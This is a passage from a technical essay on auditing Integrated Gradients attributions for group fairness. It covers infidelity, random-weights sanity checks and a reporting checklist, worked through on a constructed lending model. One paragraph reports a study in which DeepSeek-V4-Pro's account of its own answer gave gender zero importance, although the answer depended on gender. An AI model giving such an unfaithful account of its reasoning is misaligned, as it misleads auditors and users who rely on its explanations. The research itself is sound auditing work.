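where f is the model, x is the person's features, I is a randomly chosen reduction in those features, φ is the explanation, and E is the average over many choices of I. The first term is the change that the explanation predicts, and the rest is the change that occurs. Because the formula multiplies φ by the size of the reduction, φ has to be a rate. For IG, that means using the average gradient. Lowering the group 1 applicant's income by 1 gives a predicted change of 0.75 and an actual change of 0.5, so the squared error is 0.0625. Inserting the attribution of 1.5 by mistake would give 1.

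Infidelity can be high for a curved model even when the IG calculation is correct, because the average slope along a path can differ from the slope near the applicant. The impossibility theorems show why no attribution can establish how the model behaves near the applicant. Infidelity is therefore worth comparing between groups, because a gap between their attributions is hard to interpret if the attributions predict the effect of input changes well for one group and badly for the other.

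Other kinds of audit have also shown the need to change inputs directly. The tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) separates protected proxies from legitimate qualifications, then changes the proxies to see how each hiring decision responds. The size of the raw attributions failed to identify the decisions that had been changed. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in language models' own accounts of their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given a story in which Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well, then asked who is good at maths. Its answer depended on gender, among other factors, but its account gave gender an importance of zero. The paper's remedy is to keep some chance of testing the identity factor even when the model reports it as irrelevant. An IG auditor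 should likewise test the protected attribute directly, whatever its attribution.

### The random-weights test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputing the attributions. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its attributions look much like the original ones, they probably reflect the input more than the model. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and also one at a time.

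"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a trained network's layers from the top down and compared the new IG attributions with the originals. The result depended on the measure of similarity. With signed attributions, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the rankings stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised. The outline can remain because IG multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is the same for any model.

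An audit that averages absolute attributions can find a gap between groups that doesn't come from anything the model learned. Suppose incomes in one group are on average 3 units from the baseline, and those in the other are 1 unit away. In any linear model that uses income, even one with a random weight, income's mean absolute attribution is then three times as large for the first group. An auditor can test for this by recalculating the gap, not just the individual attributions, on 20 or so networks with random weights. If a similar relative gap keeps appearing, it comes from the applicants' data and the baseline.

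Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled outcomes until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the outcomes. The IG attributions again changed, particularly in sign, but kept much of the input's structure. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such attributions for a legitimate explanation.

Recent studies still use the random-weights test, in several forms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *GNN-VIEW* also compares random networks with one another, which gives a baseline for how similar the attributions of unrelated models are.

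There is no agreed threshold for passing a randomisation test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image models, IG changed more than any other method tested, but its attributions before and after randomisation still had a cosine similarity of 0.628. In one of their illustrative reports, Sarpong and Commey count a similarity below 0.1 as a pass. Cosine similarity can also mislead. Another method in *qZACH-ViT* scored 0.963, yet the most important tenth of the image before randomisation overlapped with the most important tenth afterwards by only 10.9%, when chance would give about 10%. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a method whose rank correlation stayed near 1 after the researchers randomised three layers, while a measure of visual structure fell to about 0.5. An auditor should run the test with the same statistic used to compare the groups.

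A method can also fail this test without being wrong. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a 2020 article in Distill, gives a counterexample with handwritten digits. Each image has noise scattered across it, and the brightness of the noise encodes the correct digit. One network learned to classify the digits with over 99% accuracy, while another had random weights and did no better than guessing. Expected gradients produced the same maps for both. The trained network relied on noise spread over the whole image, so a correct map for it looked like the map for the untrained network. The dataset was built to produce this result, but the article points out that nobody knows what an accurate model's map should look like for natural images.

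Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make a related objection. An ordinary picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may highlight it. They built tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one, each image contained two objects and only one determined the answer. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. They did not test IG, but their point that the result depends on the task as well as the method applies to any method. They also suspect that the test is too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

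IG would pass the randomization test on the constructed lending model, because randomizing the weights would change the signed attributions to income and history. But its attribution of zero to g would be just as misleading. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, and the Distill example suggests that for some data it isn't necessary either.

### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They do not present it as an established standard, and it covers individual explanations in general. The left column below lists their items, with three combined in one row, and the right column adds what a group comparison needs.

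| Checklist item | Addition for a group comparison |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | Whether the model receives the protected attribute |
| Features, how they are grouped, and any transformation of the attributions | The summary statistic, such as the signed mean or the mean absolute value |
| Baseline | The baseline used for each group, with its value for every feature |
| Meaning of an absent feature; path and steps; axioms satisfied | Any difference in method between groups, such as a fallback path |
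| Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Numerical error for each group, and an interval for the gap |
| Sanity checks | Results for planted discrimination, control pairs and shuffled labels |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | Separate results for each group |
| Known failure modes | Correlated proxies, and kinds of applicants missing from one group |

The checklist has no item for matching or group size, so an auditor has to add both. The report should describe the matching rule, including the features used, the distance measure and any limit on distance. It should also give the average distance, the share of each group left unmatched, and the group sizes before and after matching.

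The baseline entry needs to be precise, because "IG with group-average baselines" would describe both GCIG and CEC, the two methods from Popoola and Sheppard, which can give very different results for the same model.

Sarpong and Commey's short sample report for IG specifies an image classifier, the logit of the predicted class, a blurred baseline and 200 steps. It gives an integration error below 1% relative to a run with 2,000 steps, followed by a sanity check, a measure of stability and a measure of faithfulness. An audit report could be almost as brief, with the baseline values and matching details in an appendix.

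An audit needs separate uncertainty estimates for the sample of applicants and for the training of the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a proxy for a protected attribute is strongly correlated with another feature of similar importance, audits of two separately trained models reach opposite conclusions about the proxy half the time. If three protected attributes each have such a proxy, a single audit gets all three right one time in eight. The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions.

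That advice suits a claim about a lender's training method, but it could mislead in an audit of one deployed model. The paper attributes such reversals to the random seed, although the retrained models may actually rely on different features. An auditor who has retrained the model should therefore report the deployed model's gap first, with the range across the retrained copies beside it.

For the constructed lender, the main finding would be that a unit of income adds 1 to the score in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, while a unit of history adds 1 and 1.5, respectively. The report would give the income gap as 0.5 with a shared baseline and 1 with baselines that match each applicant's group. It would also state that the attribution to group was zero for the two applicants examined, but that switching group changed other applicants' scores by up to 1 point in either direction.
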